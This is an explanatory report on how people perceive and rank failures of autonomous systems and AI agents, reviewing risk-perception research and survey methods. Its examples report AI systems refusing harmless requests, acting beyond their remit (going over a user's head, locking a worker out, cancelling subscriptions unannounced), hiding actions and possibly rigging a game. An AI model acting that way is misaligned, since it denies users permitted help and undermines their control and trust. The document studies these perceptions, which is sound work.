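# How people rank the ways autonomous systems can fail: incompetence, harm, unexplained actions and unhelpfulness

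## What does it mean to perceive a risk, and what are the four concerns?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars and AI agents. AI agents are built on a language model and use software tools, such as a browser or an email account, on a user's behalf. People who use autonomous systems or live alongside them worry far more about some possible failures than others.

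Many worries about autonomous systems fall into four groups. The system may be incompetent, do harm, act in ways that nobody can follow, or not help. This grouping is a convenient way to sort the evidence and did not come from a survey. It leaves out some fears, such as those about privacy or lost jobs.

### Failure, hazard, harm and risk

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They complain that the same term can refer to different problems, and that different terms can refer to the same problem.

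When a robot carries a pan of boiling water across a kitchen, the water is a hazard, meaning a source of possible injury or damage. If the robot's grip slips whenever the handle is wet, that is a failure mode, meaning a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. If the water burns somebody's arm, the burn is the harm. The grip can slip for months without causing harm if the pan is empty each time, but when the pan is full, the same slip can result in a wet floor or a trip to hospital.

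Risk combines how likely the harm is with its severity, which is how bad it would be if it happened. The simplest version, which appears in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a comparison of attitudes in Germany and China, multiplies the two:

risk = probability × severity

Suppose the robot breaks a £5 plate in one session out of 20. The expected loss is 25p a session. Suppose it also scalds someone in one session out of 20,000, and an insurer values the injury at £5,000. The expected loss is again 25p a session, so by the formula the two risks are equal. Hardly anyone with a small child in the house would treat them as equal, and it is not obvious that doing so would be right.

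The parent's view is a perceived risk, which is a person's own judgement of how likely and how bad a failure would be. It can differ from the product because the person has the probability wrong or cares about something the formula omits. Accurate probabilities and consequences are also hard to obtain, as *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. The alternative is to ask people how threatening something seems and record the answer on a rating scale.

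People's answers also depend on which system they imagine, because autonomy comes in degrees. Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, describe the six levels that the SAE J3016 standard sets for cars. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 4 it completes whole journeys alone, and at Level 5 it has no steering wheel. They cite research in which the public was still confused about what vehicle automation can do. Someone who rates the risk of "a self-driving car" may therefore imagine a quite different car from the one meant by the engineer who wrote the question.

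### One kitchen, four concerns

Now suppose the owner of a home robot tells it to tidy the kitchen and goes to sit down.

The robot picks up a dinner plate, misjudges its weight and drops it. This falls under the incompetence concern, the worry that the system can't do its task correctly. Later the robot swings round with a full kettle and scalds the owner's hand. This falls under the harm concern, the worry that the system will injure people or damage property or itself.

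The robot also puts a packet of heart tablets from the worktop in a drawer and never mentions it, though nothing has broken and nobody is hurt. The opacity concern is that a system will act in ways that people cannot see or predict, or that are not explained to them. The robot might instead stop in front of every cup to ask whether it may put the cup away. The unhelpfulness concern is that a system able to do the task will refuse it, stall or burden the user.

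An AI agent told to tidy an inbox can fail in the same four ways. It might file an invoice under the wrong client, delete the only copy of a contract, cancel a subscription without saying so, or ask for confirmation on every message.

These failures differ in noticeability, meaning how easily a user would realise that one has happened. Everyone in the house hears the plate, but the owner may not notice that the tablets are missing until the next morning, when a dose is due.

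The concerns overlap. The broken plate is the clearest example, because incompetence caused it and the damage to property is a harm. The tablets began as a matter of opacity, but a missed dose would make them a matter of harm, and of incompetence too if the robot put them in the drawer because it mistook them for sweets. The robot might ask constantly about cups because it cannot tell crystal from plastic. That would be incompetence, but the owner on the sofa would see only unhelpfulness and could not know the cause. Harm can also happen without incompetence, as when a robot pours boiling water exactly where someone told it to, just after a child has put a hand there.

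If survey respondents give a high score to "the robot breaks things", they may be worried about the robot's clumsiness or about the damage, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Harm also differs by who or what is harmed. The robot can damage itself by driving off a step, hurt its user, or hurt a bystander who never agreed to be near it, such as a dinner guest. In some questionnaires, harm "to self" means harm to the respondent, but in a robot's specification it would mean damage to the robot, so scores from the two cannot be combined.

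### Dread and the unknown

Much of what researchers know about perceived risk comes from work that began in the 1970s, when the psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators asked people to judge the risks of everyday technologies. They compared experts with lay people, who had no professional training in the technologies they judged. *Rating the Risks*, an early account of the work, covers 30 activities and technologies, 25 of which had usable estimates of annual deaths. The experts' ratings followed those estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only moderately.

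Nuclear power shows how wide the gap could be. Members of the League of Women Voters and students both ranked it as the riskiest of the 30. Almost 40 per cent of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 nuclear deaths in a disastrous year, whereas the official Reactor Safety Study estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident. The two figures are not quite comparable, because prompt deaths exclude people who die later. Yet the League members' and students' risk judgements were systematic, and could be predicted almost perfectly from ratings of dread and of how deadly a mishap would be, together with people's own guesses at deaths in normal and disastrous years.

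This finding comes from the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many scales and then look for scales that rise and fall together. *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic's overview in *Science*, presents such research as an aid to policy, though whether policy should follow lay judgements is a separate dispute.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the founding 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs. The original participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. The new ones were 75 people across the United States, recruited online in 2013. Of these, 33 ranked the same 30 activities by the risk of dying from them, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky. The others did the same for benefits. Everyone then rated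 each activity on nine seven-point scales.

Factor analysis reduces the nine scales to a smaller number of underlying dimensions. If hazards that people call new also tend to be hazards whose risks they call poorly known, one dimension can stand in for both scales. Each scale gets a loading on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely the two move together. Two factors were enough in both studies, and later writers call them "unknown" and "dread". Fox-Glassman and Weber report these loadings:

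| Scale | A rating of 7 means | Unknown, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 1978 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Immediacy | delayed | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Known to those exposed | not known | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| Known to science | not known | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Control | controllable | −0.83 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.88 |
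| Newness | old | −0.87 | −0.88 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Chronic or catastrophic | catastrophic | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Common or dread | dread | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Severity | certain to be fatal | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

In the 2013 data, the dread factor covers hazards that could kill many people at once, provoke gut-level fear, feel uncontrollable and tend to be fatal. The unknown factor covers new hazards with delayed effects whose risks neither the people exposed nor scientists understand well.

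Several loadings changed between the two studies. In 1978 the catastrophic and dread scales loaded on both factors, but in 2013 they loaded substantially only on dread. Voluntariness and control both loaded on the unknown factor in 1978. In 2013 lack of control loaded on dread, and involuntary exposure was split evenly between the two factors. Slovic and his collaborators had already found lack of control loading on dread in studies from the 1980s. The samples are too small to show that the public changed its mind between the studies, and Fox-Glassman and Weber say that only qualitative comparisons are safe.

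The factors may describe group averages better than they describe how individuals perceive risk. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, repeated the study with 382 people and a list that included newer worries such as fake news. Dread and unknown reappeared as factors when the ratings were averaged across people, but individuals' ratings supported them only modestly.

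### Where the four concerns might fit

Both factors also seem to apply to autonomous systems as a whole. Naiseh and colleagues cite a study in which unfamiliarity and dread shaped how Japanese consumers saw the risks of autonomous vehicles. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of American adults, starts from the premise that AI is high in novelty and low in perceived control, which would place it towards the unfavourable end of both factors. But people who rate "AI" or "autonomous vehicles" are rating a whole technology, while the four concerns are about particular ways of failing. How those concerns line up with the factors is a matter of interpretation and would need to be tested.

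Harm seems the easiest concern to place, because the dread factor consists of injury, loss of control and gut fear. A kitchen robot is a weak example of dread, since it will not kill a crowd and a scald is rarely fatal. But who gets scalded may matter more. The owner chose to buy the robot and can perhaps switch it off, while a dinner guest has no such choice or control, so the same burn could rate higher on dread when the guest suffers it.

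Opacity might belong with the unknown factor, especially as some later versions of that factor include consequences that people cannot observe, and the tablets in the drawer fit that description. However, the 1978 scales cover whether people know the *risks* of a technology, and a person could know every risk of a robot and still have no idea why it moved the tablets. A second difficulty is that higher scores on the unknown factor went with lower perceived risk in Fox-Glassman and Weber's model. A one-unit rise on that factor went with a perceived-risk score about 4.5 points lower, while a one-unit rise in dread went with a score about 4.4 points higher. An average hazard scored 35. Part of the reason may be that people were scoring the risk of dying, and they rated less familiar hazards, such as food colouring, as unlikely to kill anyone. If opacity bothers people for a reason other than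 the risk of dying, this measure would not capture it.

Incompetence does not clearly fit any of the nine scales, because none of them measures how good a machine is at its job. The control scale covers the respondent's own skill, since the question is whether "you" can avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". The omission is understandable because the scales also had to apply to risks such as swimming and handguns.

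*Perception of Risk from Automobile Safety Defects* (Slovic, MacGregor and Kraus, 1987) comes closer, because its hazards were defects in a single kind of machine. People judged defects of the kind that lead to car recalls, and two factors again summarised their ratings. One was how uncontrollable the resulting damage would be, which resembles dread. The other was how far the manufacturer could have foreseen the defect, which has little to do with "unknown" in the earlier sense and seems closer to blame. A defect's position on the two factors was closely associated with how risky people thought it was and how often real owners complied with the recall. The factors may therefore change when people judge failures instead of technologies. A robot whose maker should have known that it could not hold a wet plate might score badly on foreseeability, which the 1978 scales do not include.

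Unhelpfulness is harder still to fit in, because a robot that asks about every cup threatens nobody. It may not be a risk at all in the sense of the nine scales. It does matter for delegation, which means giving a system the authority to carry out a task and to decide how. Fox-Glassman and Weber set out a formula from Weber's earlier work that treats the willingness to take a risky option X as a trade-off:

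risk taking(X) = perceived benefit(X) − b × perceived risk(X)

Here b is how strongly a particular person is put off by risk. In the kitchen example, the scald raises perceived risk, the endless questions lower perceived benefit, and the dropped plate plausibly does both. Any of these could lead an owner to stop using the robot. Perceived risk and perceived benefit may also be related. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found a very strong inverse relationship within individuals, so the more benefit a person saw in an activity, the less risk they saw in it. Fox-Glassman and Weber had found no relationship in their averages. If the individual pattern holds for robots, people might also come to see a useless robot as more dangerous, although we can't tell from a correlation whether the drop in perceived benefit or the rise in perceived risk comes first.

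## How do researchers find out which risks people put first?

Which risk people put first depends a good deal on how researchers ask. In *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020) asked two kinds of question of the same 67 people, who had just handled robot pets at an exhibition. The researchers first asked an open question about any concerns. Twenty people had some, most often that older people would lose human contact. The participants then scored seven issues from 1 to 7. Unequal access for poorer people ranked first, with a mean of 4.72, and reduced human contact ranked fifth, with 3.06.

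### Naming and rating

The open question is an example of free recall, in which people say whatever comes to mind. Researchers then sort (or "code") the answers into categories and count them. Seven of the 67 people (10 per cent) named reduced contact.

Free recall lets people raise concerns the researcher hadn't thought of. Of the 21 worries Bradwell and colleagues counted, four were about batteries, malfunctions or whether the robot would survive a fall. These are roughly incompetence concerns, and the list of seven issues had no item for them.

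The weakness is that when people don't mention a risk, it is hard to tell what that means. Forty people said they had no concerns, yet the whole group then rated unequal access above the middle of the scale. People also forget. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found that the failures experienced users recalled without prompting did not correspond to the ones they had encountered.

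Coding, or sorting participants' comments into categories, also adds errors. In *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging*, participants discussed robots for the home, and safety was the major concern. But the safety code covered physical injury, robots that frighten or manipulate people, social isolation, bad exercise advice and digital surveillance, and a category that broad has a good chance of ranking first. The researchers coded the question of whether a robot would damage possessions under "compatibility", although it counts as harm under this report's definition.

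Rating scales avoid the memory problem by giving everyone the same list. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), about 1,200 Americans rated their concern about various uses of AI from 1 to 7. Researchers usually report the mean for each item. Influence on elections averaged 5.34, and being manipulated into giving up information averaged 5.26. The gap is 0.08 of a point and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap by more than half their width, so the difference is weak evidence that people worry more about elections.

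People can also be divided in ways the mean doesn't show. The answers about robots caring for the elderly average almost exactly 4, "moderately concerned", but only 13 per cent of people chose 4. The two most common answers were 7 (18 per cent) and 1 (17 per cent).

Another drawback of ratings is that people can call every risk serious, because giving one risk a high score doesn't require giving another a lower one. Some researchers collect ratings without wanting a ranking. In *LLMs for health* (2026), participants rated ten risks of AI chatbots, and the researchers averaged the ten ratings into one score for each person. This score measures how worried each person is overall, but not which risk worried them most.

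### Making people choose

In forced ranking, people must put items in order, without ties. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used it to study how people assign responsibility. For example, participants read about a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong opening hours, then ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. The researchers then averaged each party's ranks, giving a score between 1 and 3.

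The same format would work for the four concerns, but a ranking doesn't show how much more one concern matters to someone than another. Someone who is terrified of being scalded and indifferent to everything else can give the same ranking as someone who is mildly bothered by all four. People also have to rank items they have no real opinion about, so the middle of a long ranking may be mostly noise.

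Best–worst scaling demands less. Respondents see a few items at a time and pick only the most worrying and the least worrying. With four items, those two choices settle five of the six possible pairs. If harm is the most worrying and unhelpfulness the least, the only open question is whether incompetence worries the person more than opacity. For longer lists, researchers show different subsets in turn, usually arranged so that every item appears equally often. The score for each item is:

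best–worst score = (times chosen most worrying − times chosen least worrying) ÷ times shown

The score runs from −1, if everyone always picks the item as least worrying, to 1, if everyone always picks it as most worrying. In the following invented example, 200 people each see all four concerns once.

| Concern | Times shown | Chosen most worrying | Chosen least worrying | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
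| Harm | 200 | 110 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Incompetence | 200 | 50 | 60 | −0.05 |
| Opacity | 200 | 30 | 50 | −0.10 |
| Unhelpfulness | 200 | 10 | 70 | −0.30 |

Harm clearly ranks first. Incompetence ranks second, but less securely, because it is only 0.05 ahead of opacity and more people chose incompetence than opacity as the least worrying of the four. People disagree more about incompetence than about opacity, which 120 of the 200 put in the middle.

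The scores are also purely relative. They add up to zero when every item appears equally often, so they would look the same whether the 200 people feared all four failures or hardly cared about any. A score of −0.30 for unhelpfulness doesn't mean that people find it acceptable.

Suppose the researcher had first asked the same 200 people, without showing them a list, what could go wrong with a home robot, and 90 had named some form of incompetence, more than named any other problem. Since only 50 people later chose incompetence as their most worrying concern, at least 40 must have named it and then chosen something else.

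Those 40 people think of incompetence first but worry most about harm, and the two answers are consistent. A dropped plate comes to mind easily because almost everyone has seen a machine botch a job, while few have seen one scald somebody. Once harm is on the list in front of them, they can compare the two and decide that the scald is worse.

Part of the gap could still come from inconsistent classification, because the researcher might count a worry about broken belongings as incompetence in the recall answers but as harm in the best–worst list.

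### Scenarios, money and complaints

Labels such as "harm" and "opacity" are as open to interpretation as "a self-driving car", so some researchers use a scenario survey, also called a vignette survey, which describes a concrete situation and asks about it. Mittal and colleagues wrote scenarios of about 150 words, based on real reports, for 23 kinds of agent failure. Each of their 73 participants read five scenarios and, for each one, said whether they had experienced that failure, how severe and noticeable it was, and how willing they would be to delegate afterwards. Researchers can also end a scenario before anything goes wrong and ask what might happen next, as Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) did with some of their 960 participants in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*.

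This method also relies on ratings, which have the same faults, but the results depend on the details of the story too. If the clumsy robot drops a plate and the secretive robot hides heart tablets, opacity will look worse than incompetence because the tablets matter more. A fair comparison would keep the stakes equal and change only the type of failure. Mittal and colleagues wrote three scenarios for each failure, so their result depends less on any one story, but only 14 to 17 people rated each failure.

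The situation is also hypothetical. In 64 of the 365 ratings, the participant thought the failure was implausible but still had to rate how serious it would be. Most people asked about a home robot have never lived with one, so they must guess how they would feel if it kept asking them about small things such as a cup.

Researchers can test what people do by putting money at stake, as in a betting experiment with robots. A researcher might give each participant £10 and let them spend part of it on having a person, instead of the robot, carry a tray of glasses. The amount they spend gives a monetary measure of their worry, but it doesn't separate their possible motives. A participant might pay because she expects the robot to drop the tray, because she dislikes any risk, or because she sees no benefit in having a robot do it. The method is also better suited to studying broken glasses than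 scalds, which researchers can't ethically stage. And people may spend £10 they have just been given more freely than their own money.

In online complaints, users describe failures they say happened, without a researcher prompting them. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight communities on Reddit, a discussion site, and used a language model to find 4,367 that described agents failing their users. The model sorted 6,623 separate failures into the 23 categories, and each category's share of the total gives its rank. When checked against human labels, the model was usually right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

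People post about what is unusual or infuriating, and they can't complain about failures they haven't noticed. More than half of the posts came from only two of the communities. A bigger problem for the four concerns is that the researchers deliberately excluded pure capability failures, such as an agent that can't solve a coding problem, so much of what counts as incompetence is missing from the data. Mittal and colleagues use the posts to discover kinds of failure, not to estimate how common each one is.

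### Four rankings that are easy to confuse

The owner of the kitchen robot could reasonably put a different concern first in answer to each of these questions:

- **What could go wrong?** He says that it might break plates, because that comes to mind first. Counting such answers shows which failure people name most often.
- **What is most likely to happen this week?** He expects it to keep stopping to ask about cups. This is a judgement of probability, and the failure can be trivial.
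- **What would be worst if it happened?** He says a scald, however unlikely it may be.
- **What would make you stop using it?** He says he would send it back if it moved his tablets again without telling him, because he would start to wonder what else it had moved.

The last question is about a decision, so the answer also depends on how useful the robot is and what the alternatives are. Visitors who handled the robot pets often gave price as a reason for not buying one, and none gave an ethical concern.

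People can rank risks very differently by likelihood than by severity. Li and colleagues cite a chatbot study by Tolsdorf and colleagues in which people judged most risks unlikely, apart from misinformation and unhelpful outputs. So unhelpfulness can rank near the top for likelihood even if hardly anyone would call it the gravest risk.

Even "severity" can mean two things. Mittal and colleagues asked how serious a failure was. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate the probability of each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 24 AI risks, so their mean severity already includes likelihood. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied on that measure at 3.49 out of 5, although the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome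 within five years and competition 16.6 per cent.

### Who answers, and what they read

The choice of participants can change how risks are ranked. *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings* analyses a workshop in which professionals cared first about whether the technology would work reliably, while members of the public cared first about how it would affect their daily lives. Incompetence would therefore probably rank higher in a survey of care-home staff than in one of residents' families. The visitors who met the robot pets had an average age of 28 and had chosen to attend an exhibition about technology and human connection, so they may well have thought more about loneliness than most people.

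People who take a survey also choose whether to answer its optional questions. Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological Variation in Studying Staff and Student Perceptions of AI*, gave university staff and students an optional comment box at the end of a questionnaire. They received 292 usable comments, and 456 people left the box empty. People who commented may have had stronger views than those who didn't, but the comments alone can't show whether they did.

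When people choose from a closed list, only the risks that the researcher included can come first. The questionnaire in *Safety Nudges* (2026) covers six concerns about chatbots: incorrect facts, harmful advice, manipulation, bias, privacy and overreliance. It leaves out unexplained and unhelpful behaviour. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) reproduces six concerns from a public consultation, including danger to safety, inaccuracy and actions whose rationale nobody can explain. None of the six is about a system that refuses or stalls, so unhelpfulness could not have come first, however annoying people find it.

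The wording of questions and answer options can affect results in subtle ways. One item in *LLMs for health* begins "It is a risk that the AI chatbot", and participants say how much they agree. A person can agree completely that a chatbot could leak private information without being worried about it. On the seven-point scale in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, six of the seven options express some degree of concern, which may make people more likely to report it.

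Hou and colleagues surveyed 815 people before and after they read articles about AI. One group read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and another read about "the mechanisms behind them". This difference barely affected their views on matters such as losing control of AI. Opinions did shift in a group that read about the dangers of AI. The findings suggest that a survey taken just after an alarming news story could give unusual results. The experiment varied the articles and not the questions, so it provides little evidence of how the phrasing of a survey question affects answers.

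### A checklist for "people rank this risk first"

According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cybersecurity risks are "consistently ranked" as the most significant concern about AI worldwide. A reader can put these questions to that claim, or to any like it:

- Did people say what came to mind, what was likely, what was worst or what would put them off using the system?
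- Did they have to choose between risks, or did they rate each one separately? The review goes on to describe other concerns as "rated lower", which suggests separate ratings.
- What was on the list, and how broad was each item? "Cybersecurity" could mean a stolen password or an attack on a power station.
- Who answered, and had they used the system?
- How far ahead of second place was the winner?
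- How many studies support the claim? For this ranking, the review cites one.

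## Which failures do members of the public name and rate highest?

Members of the public name bad answers more often than any other chatbot failure. False or poor-quality output ranks first on at least one measure in each of three recent chatbot studies. In a survey about AI as a whole, people worried most about deepfakes, scams and state surveillance, but the survey did not offer ordinary mistakes as an option.

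None of these studies ranks incompetence, harm, unexplained actions and unhelpfulness against each other. Each uses its own categories, some of which cover two of the four concerns. There is a fairly good case for putting incompetence first with chatbots, but it is much harder to say what comes second.

### What people say could go wrong with a chatbot

Li and colleagues built their survey around an invented chatbot called Waso, so that people's opinions of ChatGPT would not affect their answers. They wrote 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 failure modes, basing many on publicly reported incidents. Each scenario had two versions. One described only what the user was doing, such as asking Waso for nut-free recipes before cooking for a friend with an allergy. The other also described the outcome. In this example, Waso suggested a recipe with a nut-containing cereal and gave no warning. Each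 participant read one version of one scenario, so only 18 to 21 people read each version.

About 480 people who read the shorter version said what they thought could go wrong. Poor or unsatisfactory output appeared in 27.8 per cent of their answers, and hallucination (a false or misleading claim that the system presents as fact) in 26.7 per cent. The gap is about five answers, so the two are effectively tied.

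Hallucination is a fairly clear case of incompetence. "Poor or unsatisfactory output" is a broader category. The researchers used it for gibberish, flattery and general remarks that AI makes mistakes, and elsewhere in the survey for a complaint about wordy answers. A chatbot that buries the right answer in six paragraphs can do the job but burdens the user, so some of the 27.8 per cent probably belongs under unhelpfulness.

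These worries were less prominent before anyone mentioned failure. When participants explained their opinion of what generative AI can do, 54.8 per cent of answers were entirely positive, 15.3 per cent mentioned hallucination and 10.5 per cent poor output.

Participants rarely named failures in how companies build and release a system, such as collecting people's data without proper consent or not telling users what the system can't do. Li and colleagues think people notice the failures they encounter themselves. A user who checks an answer may catch an invented law but can't tell from the answer where the training data came from. People who used no generative AI mentioned data collection more often than users did, but there were only 63 non-users, and some may have avoided the technology because of concerns about data collection.

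This survey defined "lack of transparency" as the developer's failure to explain the system's limits, not as the system acting without explanation, so the low count for it doesn't show that people are unconcerned about unexplained actions. The survey's example of this failure was ambiguous too. In it, Waso drafts a letter to contest a parking ticket and cites precedents that don't exist. At least three of the four experts who checked this scenario thought hallucination was also a plausible explanation, and most readers would presumably notice the bad letter before the developer's missing explanation.

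People also seldom named malicious use as a failure. This may be partly due to the study design, since participants in most scenarios had to imagine themselves as the user, and people may be slow to imagine themselves acting maliciously.

### What changes when people see the failure

All participants also described a possible consequence of the failure they had imagined or read about. For five of the scenarios, the table lists the consequences that at least a fifth of readers mentioned, and how many people mentioned each.

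| The user's request | Consequences named before seeing the failure | What Waso does | Consequences named after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on a public figure for a college paper | Academic penalties (12), false beliefs (4) | Gets facts wrong | Academic penalties (16) |
| African countries beginning with K, for a trivia night | Lost productivity (13), false beliefs (9) | Says there are none | False beliefs (7), loss of trust (4) |
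| Summaries of a student's reading | Academic penalties (15), loss of creativity or critical thinking (5) | Replies with gibberish | Lost productivity (12) |
| Addresses of fun places nearby | Lost productivity (8), bodily injury (4) | Gives out a real person's contact details | Disclosure (10) |
| A story with child characters | Loss of trust (10), toxic content (8) | Refuses | Lost productivity (8) |

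The last row is the survey's closest match to the unhelpfulness concern. An author wants a story with children in it, and a safety feature blocks the harmless request. People who saw only the request worried that Waso would write something toxic. Lost productivity became a common answer only among those who had read about the refusal. This suggests that people don't readily think of overcautious refusal as a failure, although the evidence is one scenario with about 20 readers for each version. People may also have particular reason to fear that a system will be too permissive when a story involves children.

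Li and colleagues conclude that the risks people name depend more on the setting than on the kind of failure. The trivia question and the nut-free recipe both illustrate a failure of common sense, yet 17 people who saw the recipe go wrong named bodily injury, while people worried about false beliefs and lost trust at the trivia night. The researchers also found that people tended to name the same risks whether or not they had seen the failure. That holds for the first row of the table, but in about ten of the 24 scenarios, the common answers to the two versions do not overlap. People seem to foresee the consequences of a wrong answer quite well, but to be surprised by a refusal or a leaked phone number.

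The order was different when people rated how likely the failure they had read about, or something similar, was to happen in the real world. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write their essays chose "very likely", but only one person who read about the gibberish did. In general, people rated failures in how other people use AI as most likely, even though they most often named errors in its output. Li and colleagues suggest that news coverage has made misuse familiar.

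People rated physical consequences as less likely than other kinds. They may be right about chatbots, since physical harm was also the least common kind in an earlier analysis of reported incidents by some of the same researchers. But people may also expect few injuries because they worry enough about harm to avoid using AI where it could cause one. One participant had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so for a friend with a nut allergy, because "It could be life and death."

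These answers come mostly from people who know chatbots well. In the sample, 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey that Li and colleagues cite. The title of their recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted people interested in it.

### Are these failures likely?

An earlier chatbot survey produced a similar order but much lower ratings. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, asked 123 Americans in December 2024 to rate how likely a chatbot was to produce 13 kinds of output, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"). Factor analysis sorted 12 items into three groups of four, and the researchers dropped the other because it fitted more than one group.

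| Group of outputs | Mean likelihood | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and unhelpful outputs | 2.86 | 3.0 |
| Discrimination | 2.16 | 2.0 |
| Offensive language | 1.69 | 1.5 |

The top group's mean of 2.86 is just below the middle of the scale, so it is only a weak exception to the finding that people thought most risks unlikely. On average, people were undecided about misinformation and thought the other risks unlikely.

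The label "Unhelpful" is misleading here. Two of the four items in the group are about false information, including errors on subjects such as medicine or law that cause real-world harm. The other two are about outputs that are less helpful in certain languages or dialects, or for different social groups, so they measure whether everyone gets equally good service. None of the four describes a chatbot that refuses, stalls or asks too many questions. The survey is therefore decent evidence that people expect incompetence, but it provides almost no evidence about unhelpfulness as a separate concern.

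Averages for the whole sample also hide a sceptical minority. Tolsdorf and colleagues divided participants into three groups by their pattern of answers on risk, trust and fairness. The 37 people in the most sceptical group had median ratings above 3 for both misinformation and discrimination, and used chatbots less often than the others.

The more likely people thought a chatbot was to give misinformation, the less they thought they could depend on it, with a correlation of −0.63. The correlation for offensive language was weaker, at −0.29. Concern about incompetence seems more closely tied to reliance on the system than concern about offensive language is, though either the expectation or the distrust could come first.

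Participants in Li and colleagues' survey, by contrast, thought nearly every failure and consequence was likely. Li and colleagues suspect that people relate to a risk more easily through a concrete story than an abstract description. That is plausible, but the two surveys also differ in other ways. Tolsdorf and colleagues told people to think of their own experience and asked how likely a chatbot was to produce certain outputs, including extreme ones such as threats of violence. Li and colleagues asked whether something similar would happen in the real world. A person who has never received a dangerous recipe could reasonably think that they are unlikely to get one but that someone else will. Also, the participants in Li and colleagues' survey who had seen only the first half of a scenario rated a failure they had just thought of themselves, and people are unlikely to suggest something they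 consider far-fetched.

The two surveys therefore agree more closely on the order of failures than on their levels. In both, incorrect information ranks above most other failures that a user could see in a chatbot's output. Neither shows whether the typical person expects such errors to happen often.

### What counts as bad behaviour?

Surveys that mention failure may also make people sound more worried than they usually are. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 non-experts about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, starting with deliberately vague questions and moving to specific examples. Six people brought up something negative when describing what the models were and how they worked. Fourteen mentioned bad behaviour when asked what they thought of the models in general. All but two gave an example when asked how AI could be bad.

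Banks sorted the answers to that last question into seven themes and counted the separate mentions of each:

| Theme | Mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Degrading information | 25 | Errors, deepfakes, lack of transparency, lost data |
| Degrading human welfare | 13 | Causing suicide, taking jobs, making people lazy |
| Degrading human agency | 12 | Surveillance, getting out of control |
| Showing bias | 10 | Racist answers, confirming prejudices |
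| Performing poorly | 9 | Outages, repeated errors, making more work |
| Being inauthentic | 8 | Performing friendliness without feelings |
| Illegal activity | 4 | Breaching copyright, helping criminals |

Incompetence again appears to come first, but the top theme includes deepfakes, which may require a very competent system, and lack of transparency, which is closer to unexplained actions. Harm appears to be a strong second, but the "human welfare" theme covers both suicide and laziness. The counts are also of mentions, not people, so one participant could add several.

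Annoyance was much more prominent earlier in the interviews, when people talked about their own use of chatbots. They mentioned invasiveness six times, as often as inaccuracy. One person complained that Microsoft's Copilot assistant felt "very needy" and kept appearing where they did not want it. This burdens the user, so it is fairly close to the unhelpfulness concern. People may mention it more readily when thinking about their working day than when thinking about danger.

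Another participant asked a chatbot how to use jump leads. It got the direction of the cables wrong and didn't say to start one of the cars. Banks counts this as non-transparency because the chatbot's confident tone hid the mistakes. It is also incompetence, and it could have led to harm.

Banks then showed everyone seven invented conversations, each designed to illustrate a different kind of moral violation. The number who judged the behaviour bad varied widely.

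| What the AI does | Judged it bad, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Recommends chaos and contradiction to someone who wants help structuring a paper | 25 |
| Locks a worker out of leisure functions for 48 hours to meet a deadline | 21 |
| Wins a coin-flip game that it may have rigged | 20 |
| Goes over a user's head and sends military advice to superiors | 20 |
| Demoralises someone who asked for a confidence boost | 16 |
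| Invents holiday attractions, including a hotel inside a volcano | 15 |
| Reveals that it has used someone's chats to improve its performance and profits | 6 |

Participants criticized an AI more for giving useless writing advice than for being cruel to someone who'd had a bad day. This is weak evidence that people mind incompetence more than harm, because the harm consisted of unkind words and some participants thought nobody should use an AI as a therapist. Many also blamed the human in the conversation or the programmers.

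The volcano hotel example shows the difference between naming a failure and minding it more clearly. Invented facts were among the failures people named most often, yet only about half objected to this example. Several found it funny, or thought it harmless because the user seemed to realise the suggestions were false. A false answer about jump leads sounds much more sensible and is harder to dismiss as a joke.

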